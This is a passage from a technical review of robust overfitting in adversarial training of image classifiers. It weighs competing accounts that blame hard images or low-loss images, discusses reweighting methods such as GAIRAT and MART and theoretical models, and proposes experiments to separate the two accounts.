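Under the low-loss account, the never-fitted image does not cause robust overfitting. The same is true under the high-loss account if the harm comes from memorising labels. But if merely training on hard images did harm, this image would be the most harmful of the three, because it pushes on the score of its true class with a strength of 0.93 at every late step, compared with 0.33 for the late-fitted image and 0.10 for the easy one. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* gives a robust training accuracy of 92%, which means that about 4,000 of the 50,000 training images are still misclassified, so such images do exist.

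### Predictions for known results

Four results from the earlier experiments test the strict claims. The strict high-loss claim is that robust accuracy falls when, and only when, the network fits its hardest images. The strict low-loss claim is that robust accuracy falls when, and only when, the network trains on images with a low current loss.

| Experiment | Observed | Strict high-loss claim | Strict low-loss claim |
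|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the easiest 10,000 images | No fall | No fall | Fall |
| Training against a weak attack | Little or no fall | Fall | Fall |
| Leaving out images with a high current loss from about epoch 100 | Fall | No fall | Fall |
| Leaving out the hardest 30% from the start | No fall | No fall | Fall |

Removing low-loss images also stops the network from fitting hard images, so both accounts predict the same result and the table leaves this test out.

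Neither claim holds in its strict form. The high-loss claim correctly predicts two results and the low-loss claim one, but neither explains the result with weak attacks well. Images are ranked by difficulty, so every run has a hardest fifth, and a network trained against a weak attack fits that fifth more fully than usual. The network also trains almost entirely on low-loss images. Both claims therefore predict that robust accuracy will fall, but it hardly does.

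Both sides can reply by adding a condition about the budget. For the high-loss account, fitting a hard image does harm only if the attack is strong enough to make the label unsuitable. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argued this from the start, so the condition changes their account little. Yu and colleagues limit their claim to strong attacks because, they argue, a weak attack has little strength to lose as the network becomes more robust. This is consistent, but it means that low-loss examples do damage only when the attack is strong enough that their loss should be high.

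Yu and colleagues' removal of high-loss images is the best evidence against the high-loss account. Defenders of that account can answer that, if the loss cutoff was high enough, images that the model fits late stayed in training. This reply is weaker for lower cutoffs, and Yu and colleagues tried several loss ranges. Lee and colleagues intervened at about the same epoch but removed a fixed set of hard images, and robust accuracy improved. The two experiments may have removed quite different images, which could explain why their results appear to conflict.

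Defenders of the low-loss account have to explain two results, the training on easy images and the pruning of hard ones. They can reply that Yu and colleagues blame only "some" low-loss data, and that the split between originally low and newly low images points to the newly low ones. The easiest 10,000 images contain few that become low-loss late, and pruning the hardest 30% removes many that would have. This reply explains both results, but the images it blames are mostly hard ones by average loss. It therefore gives up the claim about the easy image, which was the clearest point of disagreement between the two accounts.

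The two accounts still disagree about why fitting the late-fitted image does harm. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that its label is too confident, which a softer label would fix. Yu and colleagues argue that the attack on it has become too weak, and they would raise its loss while keeping the label.

### Methods that treat hard and easy images differently

Both sides also argue that if a method stops robust overfitting by limiting the influence of one group of images, that group must have been the cause. Liu and colleagues apply this argument to methods that limit the influence of hard images, and add that methods that concentrate on hard images do not produce truly robust networks. The table compares five methods from the dispute, including misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) and geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT).

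| Method | Hard images | Easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training | Labels move towards the network's own predictions, and the images count for less | Labels change little |
| Instance-adaptive budgets | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
| MART | More weight on keeping predictions stable under attack | Less weight |
| GAIRAT | More weight in the loss | Almost no weight |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | A shift in the network's weights raises the loss | The same shift applies |

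Liu and colleagues reran self-adaptive training for 200 epochs, switching it on after epoch 90, and measured its effect on each difficulty group. The hardest images received much smaller weights than the easiest. The network's predictions also matched the adapted labels of hard images much more often than their original labels, while for easy images the difference was small. If the network keeps classifying a photograph of a cat as a dog, the label gradually moves towards "dog", and the network no longer has to memorise "cat". For instance-adaptive budgets, they found a correlation of 0.88 between how easy an image was and the size of its budget.

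These measurements show that both methods train less aggressively on hard images. That may not be why the methods work, because instance-adaptive budgets also strengthen the attack on easy images.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence from their own method for fast adversarial training, which saves computation by carrying each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next. They weight each image by the probability that the network gives its true class under attack. In a batch of only the three invented images, just before the learning rate drops, the easy one would count 2.2 times as much as usual and each hard one about 0.4 times as much. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, this weighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Using adapted labels instead raised it to 51.17%.

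The weighting gives low-loss images more influence without softening their labels or strengthening the attack on them. Robustness improves, which we would not expect under the low-loss account. However, these accuracies were measured after only 38 epochs, and the baseline figure comes from a public leaderboard rather than a matched run.

### GAIRAT and stronger attacks

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT; Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposed an earlier explanation of robust overfitting that resembles the low-loss account. In this explanation, more images become "guarded" as training goes on, meaning that the attack rarely flips their predictions. Most of the training then goes to these images and only reinforces what the network has already learned, while the few images that are still easy to attack get too little.

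They measure how guarded an image is by κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network keeps classifying it correctly. They avoid using the loss for this because adversarial training teaches the network to prevent high losses, which makes the loss a poor guide to which images matter. One of their weight functions is

$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

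where K is the total number of steps and λ shifts the curve. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that fails after three steps has a weight of 0.98, one that fails after seven has 0.02, and one that withstands all ten has 0.00005. The algorithm then divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. If 80 images out of 100 withstand the whole attack and the other 20 fail at once, those 20 each count about five times as much as usual.

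The next table gives results, in per cent, for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. PGD+ is a stronger test that runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

| Method | Best, PGD-20 | Final, PGD-20 | Drop (points) | Best, PGD+ | Final, PGD+ | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.96 | 46.73 | 5.23 | 51.28 | 46.08 | 5.20 |
| GAIRAT | 57.81 | 53.76 | 4.05 | 55.61 | 50.32 | 5.29 |

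GAIRAT seems to make the network much more robust, but it barely reduces the drop in robust accuracy, and under PGD+ it doesn't reduce it at all. This is hard to explain on the low-loss account, because weights like those above nearly leave out the images with the lowest losses, and robust accuracy still falls by 4 or 5 points. A defender of that account could reply that GAIRAT lets losses go lower than the 1.5 floor does, since an image keeps its weight until it withstands most of the attack.

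GAIRAT's reported gain in robustness was largely illusory. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and attacked it with a modified PGD that multiplies the network's scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. GAIRAT's accuracy was 43.89%, compared with the 53.76% that Zhang and colleagues reported under ordinary PGD-20. Under PGD+ with the same change, it was 43.27%. Multiplying the scores weakened the attack on plain adversarial training, so the figure to compare is its 46% accuracy without the change, which is higher than GAIRAT's.

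Multiplying the scores can change which classes the attack mainly raises. Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0, its closest rival 0.9 and the eight other classes 0.5 each. In ordinary PGD, 16% of the gradient on the wrong classes' scores goes to raising the rival, and the rest is spread over the classes further behind. With all scores multiplied by 10, the rival gets 87%. This probably accounts for part of the effect, since training that gives most images almost no weight does little to separate their scores. Hitaj and colleagues also note that running PGD for 200 steps made little difference, so a longer attack would not have exposed the problem.

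*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same weakness in GAIRAT and in MAIL, another reweighting method, and suggests that earlier methods tended to target robustness to PGD because AutoAttack was still fairly new. It also finds that multiplying the scores is not the strongest possible attack, so GAIRAT's true robust accuracy may be below 43%.

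Liu and colleagues cite this failure in support of the high-loss account. It shows that concentrating on hard images is a poor way to make a network robust, but the dispute is about why robust accuracy falls during training, not how high it is. GAIRAT also nearly ignores most of the training set late in the run, which alone could make a network less robust, regardless of the hard images' effect.

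### Remedies built on opposite premises

Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), noticed that methods of this kind contradict one another. MART concentrates on images that friendly adversarial training tries to avoid. (Friendly adversarial training stops the attack soon after it succeeds, so hard images get weaker perturbations.) To compare the methods, they rank images by a running average of the true-class probability under attack:

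$$c_i^{(t)} = \alpha\, c_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{y_i}(x_i')$$

Here t is the epoch, α controls how quickly earlier epochs lose weight in the average, and the last term is the current probability of the true class. Harder images have a lower c.

By their assessment, MART and GAIRAT push the network to become robust on hard images and make robust overfitting worse. Friendly adversarial training and temporal ensembling, which push less on hard images, reduce it, as does self-adaptive training. This pattern favours the high-loss account. But Zhang and colleagues say that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting. Their own figures leave room for disagreement, because the drop in robust accuracy is about a point smaller than in plain training under one attack and slightly larger under the other. That assessment also omits MLCAT and adversarial weight perturbation, which don't fit the pattern because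 they reduce robust overfitting without specifically pushing less on hard images.

Temporal ensembling targets hard images, MLCAT targets low-loss images and adversarial weight perturbation targets neither, but all three cut the drop on CIFAR-10 to less than a point under PGD. If the strict claims cannot both be true, at least one of these remedies works for a different reason than its designers gave, and we can't tell which from the size of the drop.

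Temporal ensembling holds the network to its earlier, unsure predictions on the late-fitted image, and MLCAT makes the loss harder to reduce once it reaches 1.5. Both leave the network less confident about the image than it would otherwise be. A remedy can work by interrupting any step between the original cause and the overfitting, so its success doesn't show that its designers identified that cause.

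A method is more informative if it changes the treatment of only one group. Ge and colleagues did this with TRADES, whose loss has two parts. One fits the labels of unaltered images and has a weight of 1. The other penalises differences between the predictions on an unaltered image and on its perturbed version, and has a weight of 6. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. From epoch 50, when the learning rate dropped, they changed one weight at a time for either the hardest or the easiest 30% of images.

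| Change | Hardest 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Label weight raised to 1.5 | Clean accuracy rises, but robust overfitting becomes severe | Little effect |
| Label weight lowered to 0.5 | Robust overfitting eases, but clean accuracy drops a lot | Little effect |
| Stability weight lowered (to 4 for hard images, 1 for easy) | Clean accuracy rises at a small cost in robustness | A worse trade |
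| Stability weight raised (to 8 for hard images, 18 for easy) | A worse trade | Robustness rises at a small cost in clean accuracy |

The label-weight results are some of the best evidence that fitting hard images causes the fall, because the two groups are the same size and stay fixed, and the runs are identical until epoch 50. Fitting the labels of hard images does harm even when the images are unaltered, which the label-noise argument doesn't obviously predict.

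The lack of effect on easy images is weaker evidence, because the label weight multiplies a gradient that is already small. If the network gives an easy image a probability of 0.99, raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 increases the gradient from 0.01 to 0.015. For a hard image at 0.4, the gradient increases from 0.6 to 0.9. Under most accounts, the same change in weight should therefore matter more for hard images. A defender of the low-loss account could add that the larger weight makes the network fit hard images faster, so more of them become low-loss late in the run.

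Ge and colleagues also found that robust accuracy declined less when they gave easy images a still larger stability weight. They conclude that training should keep working on easy images. This may conflict less with Yu and colleagues' recommendation than it seems to, because the stability term only penalizes differences between the predictions before and after the attack. If the predicted probabilities are 0.98 before and 0.90 after, lowering the first reduces the penalty, and so does raising the second. A larger weight on this term may therefore keep the network from becoming too confident about easy images, which is close to what MLCAT is designed to do.

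## Explanations on which both sets of results could hold

Leaving out hard images can stop robust overfitting, and so can leaving out low-loss images. Both results make sense if the two groups are largely the same images at different points in training. They also make sense if loss only tracks some other change in the network that causes the overfitting.

### Hard images that the network has fitted

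The simplest explanation for both sets of results would be that hard images cause robust overfitting when the network fits them, which is also when their loss becomes low. Removing either hard images or images whose loss falls below 1.5 would prevent this. It would also explain why, in the 2022 experiments by Yu, Han and colleagues, most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped.

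The obvious check is to count how many of those newly low-loss images are also hard by average loss. Yu, Han and colleagues did not report this overlap, and neither did Liu, Lee, Chengyu Dong and their colleagues in their studies of hard images.

Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and used each network from its best epoch. They call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. Of the 50,000 training images, 5,217 were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable. They then built training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Under PGD training, robust test accuracy fell more steeply the more unlearnable images the set contained.

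This is good evidence that fitting hard images does harm, because the size of the training set stayed the same while the share of hard images varied. Selecting images at the best epoch also prevents memorisation late in the run from affecting which images count as hard.

It doesn't settle the overlap, though. A misclassified image can have a loss as low as 0.69, so some unlearnable images may already have been below 1.5 when the learning rate dropped. The best epoch can also come up to 20 epochs after the drop. Images the network learns in between also become newly low, while robust test accuracy is still rising, so some of the newly low images are probably helpful.

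Larger networks are a problem for the hypothesis that unlearnable images drive the fall. With PGD training alone, ten ResNet-18 runs all misclassified the same 8,360 images at their best epochs, but the number was only 2,608 for ten runs of a Wide ResNet. If the hypothesis is right, the wider network should overfit much less. But in the 2023 experiments by Yu and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 6.08 points for a PreAct ResNet-18 and by 6.57 for the same kind of Wide ResNet.

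The wide networks may have already memorised some hard images by their best epoch, with different images memorised in each run. More than half of the training images were classified correctly in some Wide ResNet runs and incorrectly in others, compared with about 31% for ResNet-18. Alternatively, memorising each image may harm a larger network more than a smaller one. Nobody has tested either explanation.

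The hypothesis would be wrong if robust accuracy still fell in a run that kept the loss on hard images high and let the network fit everything else.

### Features learned from low-loss images

Yu and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) asked whether the harm from low-loss data comes from the images or from the perturbations added to them. Starting at epoch 100, one of their training runs left out images with a loss below 1.7. A second, otherwise identical run kept those images but removed their perturbations.

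Removing the images greatly reduced the fall in robust accuracy, but the fall was still severe when only the perturbations were removed. The same happened with a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-100 and with TRADES. Yu and colleagues conclude that the natural images are the source of the overfitting.

The run supports only a weaker conclusion, that removing the perturbations doesn't prevent robust overfitting. With the perturbations removed from a large part of the training set, the model is no longer trained to be robust on those images, and robust accuracy could fall for that reason alone.

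Natural images don't cause this kind of fall in ordinary training, so Yu and colleagues add a role for the attack. They describe a vicious cycle:

1. On some low-loss training images, the network becomes much more robust than it is on new images.
2. The attack adapts. If the network is weak on an image, the attack mostly exploits fragile features. If the network resists that, the attack has to go after the robust features instead.
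3. Training on the result makes the network worse at using those robust features on new images.
4. Robustness on new images declines, which widens the gap and strengthens the effect.

To imitate the fall, Yu and colleagues changed the training images between epochs 50 and 100, before robust overfitting normally starts. They gave each image an extra adversarial perturbation in the opposite direction and then attacked it as usual. Extra perturbations of 2/255 to 8/255 lowered robust test accuracy. When they steadily increased the extra perturbation budget over the 50 epochs, robust test accuracy declined much as it does in robust overfitting. Random noise of the same size did not have this effect.

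The simulation increased the budget of the extra, reversed perturbation, so it does not show that a stronger training attack produces the fall. Reversing an attack presumably makes an image easier to classify by adding a hint that suits the current network. The network can then lower its training loss by relying on the hint, which new images lack. That resembles memorisation, but ordinary training adds no such hints, so the run shows one way to produce a fall but not whether the usual fall happens that way.

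Another of their experiments fits the cycle poorly. From epoch 100 they changed the attack budget for low-loss images only, trying values from 0 to 24/255, and tested every network at 8/255. Robust accuracy fell less with larger budgets, and above about 16/255 the fall almost disappeared. If attacks on low-loss images spoiled robust features, stronger attacks should have made the fall worse. A simpler explanation is that a strong attack keeps the loss on these images high, so the network can't finish fitting them.

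The benefit was also smaller at the budgets Yu and colleagues chose for their final comparison. The drop under AutoAttack shrank from 6.08 to 3.40 points for PreAct ResNet-18 but only from 6.57 to 5.82 for the Wide ResNet.

Yu and colleagues blame robust overfitting on perturbations of some of the low-loss data, but say that it is generally intractable to identify exactly which data. They use a loss threshold as a rough substitute, and set it to 7.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. A loss of 7.0 corresponds to a true-class probability of 0.0009, compared with 0.005 for guessing among the 200 classes, so their "low-loss" data includes images on which the network does worse than guessing.

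The first step of the cycle gives a better clue, because it requires images on which the network is far more robust when it trains on them than when it doesn't. In Lee and colleagues' memorisation test, this difference was much larger for hard images than for easy ones. It is therefore largest for hard images that the network has fitted, and the cycle may explain how they cause harm. This explanation would be wrong if the fall came mainly from easy images on which the network is about as robust whether it trains on them or not.

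### Over-memorisation

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, look for a shared cause of overfitting in adversarial and ordinary training. They describe what they call over-memorisation, in which the network suddenly becomes very confident about certain training images and stays confident even if those images are removed from training.

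In their clearest experiment, Lin and colleagues used ordinary training on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the share of images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20%. They then left out either all or only some of these images for the rest of the run.

| Confident images left out after the learning rate dropped | Gap between training and test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.84 |
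| All | 4.63 |
| Only those already confident before the drop | 5.57 |
| Only those that became confident after it | 4.42 |

Images that the network was confident about early in training seem to help, while those it became confident about later seem to hurt. The network also retained the later ones better. After Lin and colleagues removed all the images it was confident about, the average loss on the later ones rose by only 0.01, much less than on the early ones.

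These effects are small. The best result in the table improves on normal training by 0.42 points, or about 42 test images. More importantly, test error in ordinary training rose by only 0.14 points between the best epoch and the last. If the same sudden confidence raises test error by 0.14 points without an attack and by 7 points with one, confidence alone can't explain robust overfitting, and something about the attack must make that confidence more harmful.

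Lin and colleagues did not repeat the split between early and late images in adversarial training. They found that the network also becomes confident about many images when robust overfitting begins, and that the images it is confident about with and without the perturbation overlap by about 90%. So from epoch 100 they left out images whose loss without the perturbation was below 1.5. The table gives their results for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

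| Test attack | Training | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | All images | 52.33 | 45.16 | 7.17 |
| PGD-20 | Confident images left out | 55.48 | 52.52 | 2.96 |
| AutoAttack | All images | 48.02 | 42.70 | 5.32 |
| AutoAttack | Confident images left out | 42.87 | 32.90 | 9.97 |

Leaving out the confident images removes more than half of the drop under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack it nearly doubles the drop and leaves the network almost 10 points less robust. The 2022 removal experiments had no AutoAttack results, so part of the improvement there may also have been an artifact of testing with PGD.

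The comparison isn't exact, because an image normally has a lower loss without an attack than with one, so the same threshold of 1.5 removes more images here. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing images discards useful information. On CIFAR-100, removal reduced the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.38 to 2.82 points, but final accuracy was lower than in normal training.

Lin and colleagues got better results by keeping the low-loss images and applying random transformations to them, repeating the transformation if the loss stayed below the threshold. The drop in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.79 points, compared with 4.12 points for the same kind of transformation without selection by loss.

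Over-memorisation therefore suggests that the images responsible are those whose loss becomes low late in training. But the direct evidence comes from ordinary training, and Lin and colleagues did not check whether those images are hard. A test could split the images in adversarial training by when the model becomes confident on them, and measure robustness with AutoAttack. The explanation would fail if the images with early confidence caused most of the robust overfitting.

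### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues explain robust overfitting in terms of the features the network uses to recognise a class, rather than particular images. For example, both automobiles and trucks have wheels. Wheels help the network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a photograph of an automobile.

While the loss on an automobile image is high, the network can lower it by using wheels, which trucks also have. Once the loss is fairly low, the remaining probability on "truck" keeps it from falling further, because a one-hot label penalises all of that probability. The network then relies more on features that only automobiles have. It fits the training images better but has fewer other features to rely on when an attack disrupts those in a new image.

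To measure this, Wei and colleagues multiply each value in the last hidden layer by its weight in the score for the image's class. They average the results over the attacked test images in each class i to get a vector A_i. The similarity between these vectors shows how much the classes rely on the same features:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\left(0,\ \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}\right)$$

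The score is 0 if no two classes share features and 90 if all ten CIFAR-10 classes use exactly the same ones.

| Training ε | Score at epoch 10 | Score at best epoch | Final score | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 (%) | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
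| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

The score rises and falls with robust accuracy within each run, and it also fits the way robust overfitting changes with the budget. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the score hardly differs between the best epoch and the last. Above 8/255, the drop in accuracy shrinks again, from 5.3 points to 3.2, and so does the drop in the score. Wei and colleagues suggest that very strong attacks prevent the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose. The hypothesis about fitted hard images can also explain this if the network can't fit those images against such strong attacks.

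But the score can't fully explain robustness. At 8/255 the final network has about half the score of the network at epoch 10, yet it is almost 6 points more robust.

Wei and colleagues also analyse a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attack can change any feature by up to ε. Training tries to maximise the average lead of the true class over its closest rival. The weight on shared features then disappears above a certain budget, for the following reasons:

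1. An attack reduces the lead by 2ε for each unit of weight, because it lowers a feature of the true class and raises one of the rival's.
2. A unit of weight on the class's own feature therefore adds μ − 2ε to the average lead.
3. Each rival lacks one of the true class's two shared features. The closest rival is the one that lacks the weaker of the two, and the smaller of two random draws averages only μ − σ/√π.
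4. A unit of weight on the shared features therefore adds μ − σ/√π − 2ε. This becomes negative when ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2.

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.36. At ε = 0.4, a class's own feature still adds 0.20 to the lead, while shared features subtract 0.08. Wei and colleagues prove that dropping the shared features still makes the classifier less robust, and that label smoothing raises the limit. The model covers only the end of training at each budget, so it doesn't produce a rise followed by a fall.

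This explanation doesn't identify which examples are harmful. Wei and colleagues did not rank images by difficulty or remove any. The pressure to drop shared features could come from easy images, such as an automobile to which the network gives a probability of 0.7 for "automobile" and 0.3 for "truck". Its loss is 0.36, and to reduce that to 0.01 the network may have to ignore the wheels, which trucks also have. If thousands of images like this cause robust overfitting, the low-loss account is right about easy images. The pressure could equally come from hard images that look like two classes at once. In either case, a collapse in the score during a run without robust overfitting, such as training on the easiest images alone, would be evidence against the explanation.

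### Memorised noise

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask why adversarially trained networks do well on unaltered test images but poorly on attacked ones. They begin with a classifier that stores the training labels. It returns a training image's label for any input within the perturbation budget of that image, and acts like an ordinary, non-robust classifier everywhere else. It is therefore perfectly robust on the training set but no more robust than an ordinary classifier on new images.

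Storing the labels this way takes only about N × D extra weights for N training images with D pixel values each (ignoring logarithmic factors). Li and Li prove that a classifier that is robust on new images can, in the worst case, need a number of weights that grows exponentially with D.

They also show how training can lead to such memorisation. In their model, each image has one patch with a signal that indicates its class and other patches of random noise. A two-layer network learns in three stages:

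1. The network learns part of the signal.
2. The attack cancels nearly all of the signal, so learning more of it hardly reduces the adversarial loss.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image, which does reduce the loss.

At the end of training, the network classifies unaltered new images by the signal, but its error under attack is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training images, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on the test set. The test result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack budget was equal to the length of the signal. The attack could therefore erase the signal completely, so no classifier relying on it could have been robust on new images.

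We can't tell from the theory which examples do the harm, because in it all images have an equally strong signal and the network memorises the noise in every one. If real networks worked this way, removing hard images should help no more than removing random ones, but Chengyu Dong and colleagues found that removing hard images helps much more. Also, Li and Li use "robust overfitting" to mean the gap between training and test accuracy, not the fall in test accuracy.

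Lee and Chung change the model to include two kinds of image. Learnable images carry a signal that the network can use and the attack can't erase, while unlearnable images carry a signal the network can't represent. Once the network has learned the usable signal, the loss on learnable images is low and they have little further effect on the weights. The unlearnable images keep changing the weights until the network memorises their noise.

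Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error goes to zero if all the training images are learnable, but ends up at one half or more if even a few are unlearnable. The unlearnable images lead to errors on new images because an attacker can exploit the noise the network has memorised. If the network has learned to associate a certain speckle pattern with "cat", adding a similar pattern to a photograph of a dog can outweigh the evidence for "dog".

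In this theory, the harmful examples are images that have a high loss early in training and a low loss once the network has memorised them, as the hypothesis about fitted hard images requires. Low loss is harmless in itself, since the learnable images have it too. The contrast between the two theories also suggests that the attack budget matters because a stronger attack may erase the usable signal from more images, leaving the network with only noise to fit. Neither paper tests this on real images.

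Lee and Chung tested whether networks treat the unlearnable images as noise by shuffling their labels. ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them, and robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. Lee and colleagues had found the same contrast between hard and easy images. The contrast suggests that the harm comes from memorising, whatever the label, and that a correct label's excessive confidence isn't essential.

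In PGD training, 10.21% of test images were classified correctly under attack at the best epoch but incorrectly at the last, while 3.30% went the other way. Without an attack, the final network still classified more than 95% of the first group correctly, so for most of these images it had lost only robustness. We would expect this if the network had memorised noise, but also if it had stopped using shared features, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

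Evidence from distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's predictions, also points to the unlearnable images. Lee and Chung compared two teachers using five distillation methods. One teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images were nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.06, and the other's were uncertain, with an average entropy of 1.88 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30). Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak, compared with 0.53 for students of the uncertain teacher. The confident teacher produced worse students even though it was the more robust of the two, with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack against 57.71%.

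As with other soft labels, the teacher's labels may have changed the students' training on easy images too. A sharper test would use a teacher that is unsure only about easy images. If its students also kept their robustness, memorised noise from unlearnable images could not be the main cause of robust overfitting.

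## Experiments that could decide between the accounts

The removal experiments so far sort images either by difficulty or by current loss. Late in training, many hard images have a low loss, so the two methods select overlapping groups and neither can show which property matters. Sorting by both at once could separate the two effects. That experiment and the four others in this section are proposals. Researchers have done parts of them, but nobody appears to have run any in full.

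### Crossing difficulty with current loss

On CIFAR-10, with PreAct ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the main experiment would go like this:

1. Train five reference networks for 200 epochs each and average the difficulty ranks of every image across the five runs. Within each class, call the harder half of the images hard and the other half easy.
2. Train a new network on the full training set to epoch 99, just before the first cut in the learning rate, and save it.
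3. Continue from this checkpoint to epoch 200 several times. Each continuation is a branch.
4. In every batch of a branch, attack all the images and sort them into four cells: hard or easy, with a current loss above or below 1.5. Leave out the gradients of one cell when updating the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from five random starting points.

The branches are identical up to epoch 99, so any later differences come from the missing cell or from chance. In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared runs that were identical up to epoch 100, but they sorted images only by current loss. Lee and colleagues changed the training of hard images from epoch 90, but they sorted images only by difficulty.

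The ranking should come from separate runs so that an image doesn't count as easy just because one network happened to fit it early. Some training methods also distort their own rankings. Lee and colleagues added smoothing by difficulty to MART, which weights images by the network's confidence. Robust accuracy was 52.84% when they measured difficulty in a MART run and 53.2% when they measured it in a TRADES run, a small difference in favour of the separate ranking. A second ranking that uses only epochs 1 to 99 would check whether the result depends on counting late fitting as part of difficulty.

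Splitting each class into an easier and a harder half should give enough contrast. Chengyu Dong and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 this way and trained on each half alone. The easier half produced almost no robust overfitting, while the harder half produced much more.

Images move between cells during a run. Suppose that at epoch 99, 21,000 of the 25,000 easy images and 5,000 of the 25,000 hard ones have a loss below 1.5, and that by the end of the run these counts rise to 24,500 and 21,000. Then about 16,000 hard images and 3,500 easy ones cross the threshold while robust accuracy is falling.

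The high-loss account has to be split into two versions before we can derive predictions from it. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to "the model's attempt to fit hard adversarial instances", which could mean that the harm occurs while the loss is still high and the gradients are large. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues blame memorised labels, so the harm should occur as the network becomes confident about hard images. This second version leads to the same predictions here as the hypothesis that hard images do harm once the network has fitted them.

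| Cell left out from epoch 99 | High-loss account: trying to fit hard images does harm | Low-loss account: training on any low-loss image does harm | Fitted-hard-example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, high loss | Little or no fall | Usual fall | Little or no fall |
| Hard, low loss | Most of the fall remains | Somewhat smaller fall | Little or no fall |
| Easy, high loss | Usual fall | Usual fall | Usual fall |
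| Easy, low loss | Usual fall | Much smaller fall | Usual fall |

Leaving out hard images when their loss is low separates the first and third columns. The network still trains on these images whenever their loss is above 1.5, but it can't fit them completely. Leaving out easy images when their loss is low tests the low-loss account, because they make up most of the low-loss images for much of the run. Almost no easy images have a high loss, so leaving those out mainly checks that the procedure itself does no damage.

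In the branch without hard, high-loss images, the loss on some excluded images could fall below 1.5, which would return them to training. One version of this branch should therefore permanently exclude every hard image whose loss was high at epoch 99.

### Matching the branches

Each branch needs a control that leaves out as many images from each class in every batch as the branch does, but chooses them at random. The classes must match because hard images may be more common in some classes than in others. Ranking images within each class also keeps the hard group from consisting mostly of one class, such as cats.

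The same number of hard and easy images can influence the weights by different amounts. Leaving out ten hard images with a true-class probability of 0.5 removes 5 units of gradient on the true-class scores, while leaving out ten easy ones at 0.9 removes 1. A second set of branches should match these totals, for example by leaving out 50 easy images for every ten hard ones.

The remaining updates also get smaller if the algorithm still divides by the original batch size, as Yu and colleagues' algorithm does. Their penalty on large weights, with a coefficient of 0.0005, stayed the same and therefore had a larger relative effect. Running each branch with and without rescaling its gradient to the size of the full batch's gradient would show whether this matters.

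The rule for what counts as low loss may matter more than any of these controls. A fixed threshold of 1.5 also acts as a loss floor, which is the main objection to the original removal experiment. A quantile rule, such as leaving out the 30% of images with the lowest loss in each batch, sets no fixed floor. If those images all have losses below 0.02 late in training, the network still trains on an image with a loss of 0.1 and can memorise a hard label almost completely. If the fall in robust accuracy disappears under both rules, the low-loss account gains support. If it disappears only under the fixed threshold, the floor is the likelier explanation.

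Data augmentation complicates both rules. Yu and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the CIFAR images during training but used no augmentation on SVHN. A crop that cuts off a dog's head may raise the loss from 1.3 to 1.8 and move the image into another cell for one update. Attacking the uncropped images once per epoch and averaging each image's loss over the last five epochs would make the cell assignments more stable. The gradients would still come from the cropped images.

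### Effects on the images that remain

Leaving one group of examples out of training changes the losses of the others. Without easy images, for instance, the network might fit hard ones faster, because gradients from the easy images no longer counteract those from the hard ones. It might also fit them more slowly, because easy images teach it features that hard images share.

To detect this, every branch should record the loss on each of the 50,000 images every epoch, including the images it leaves out. The useful figures are the median loss in the hard and easy halves and the share of each half with a loss below 0.69, which means the true class has a probability above one half.

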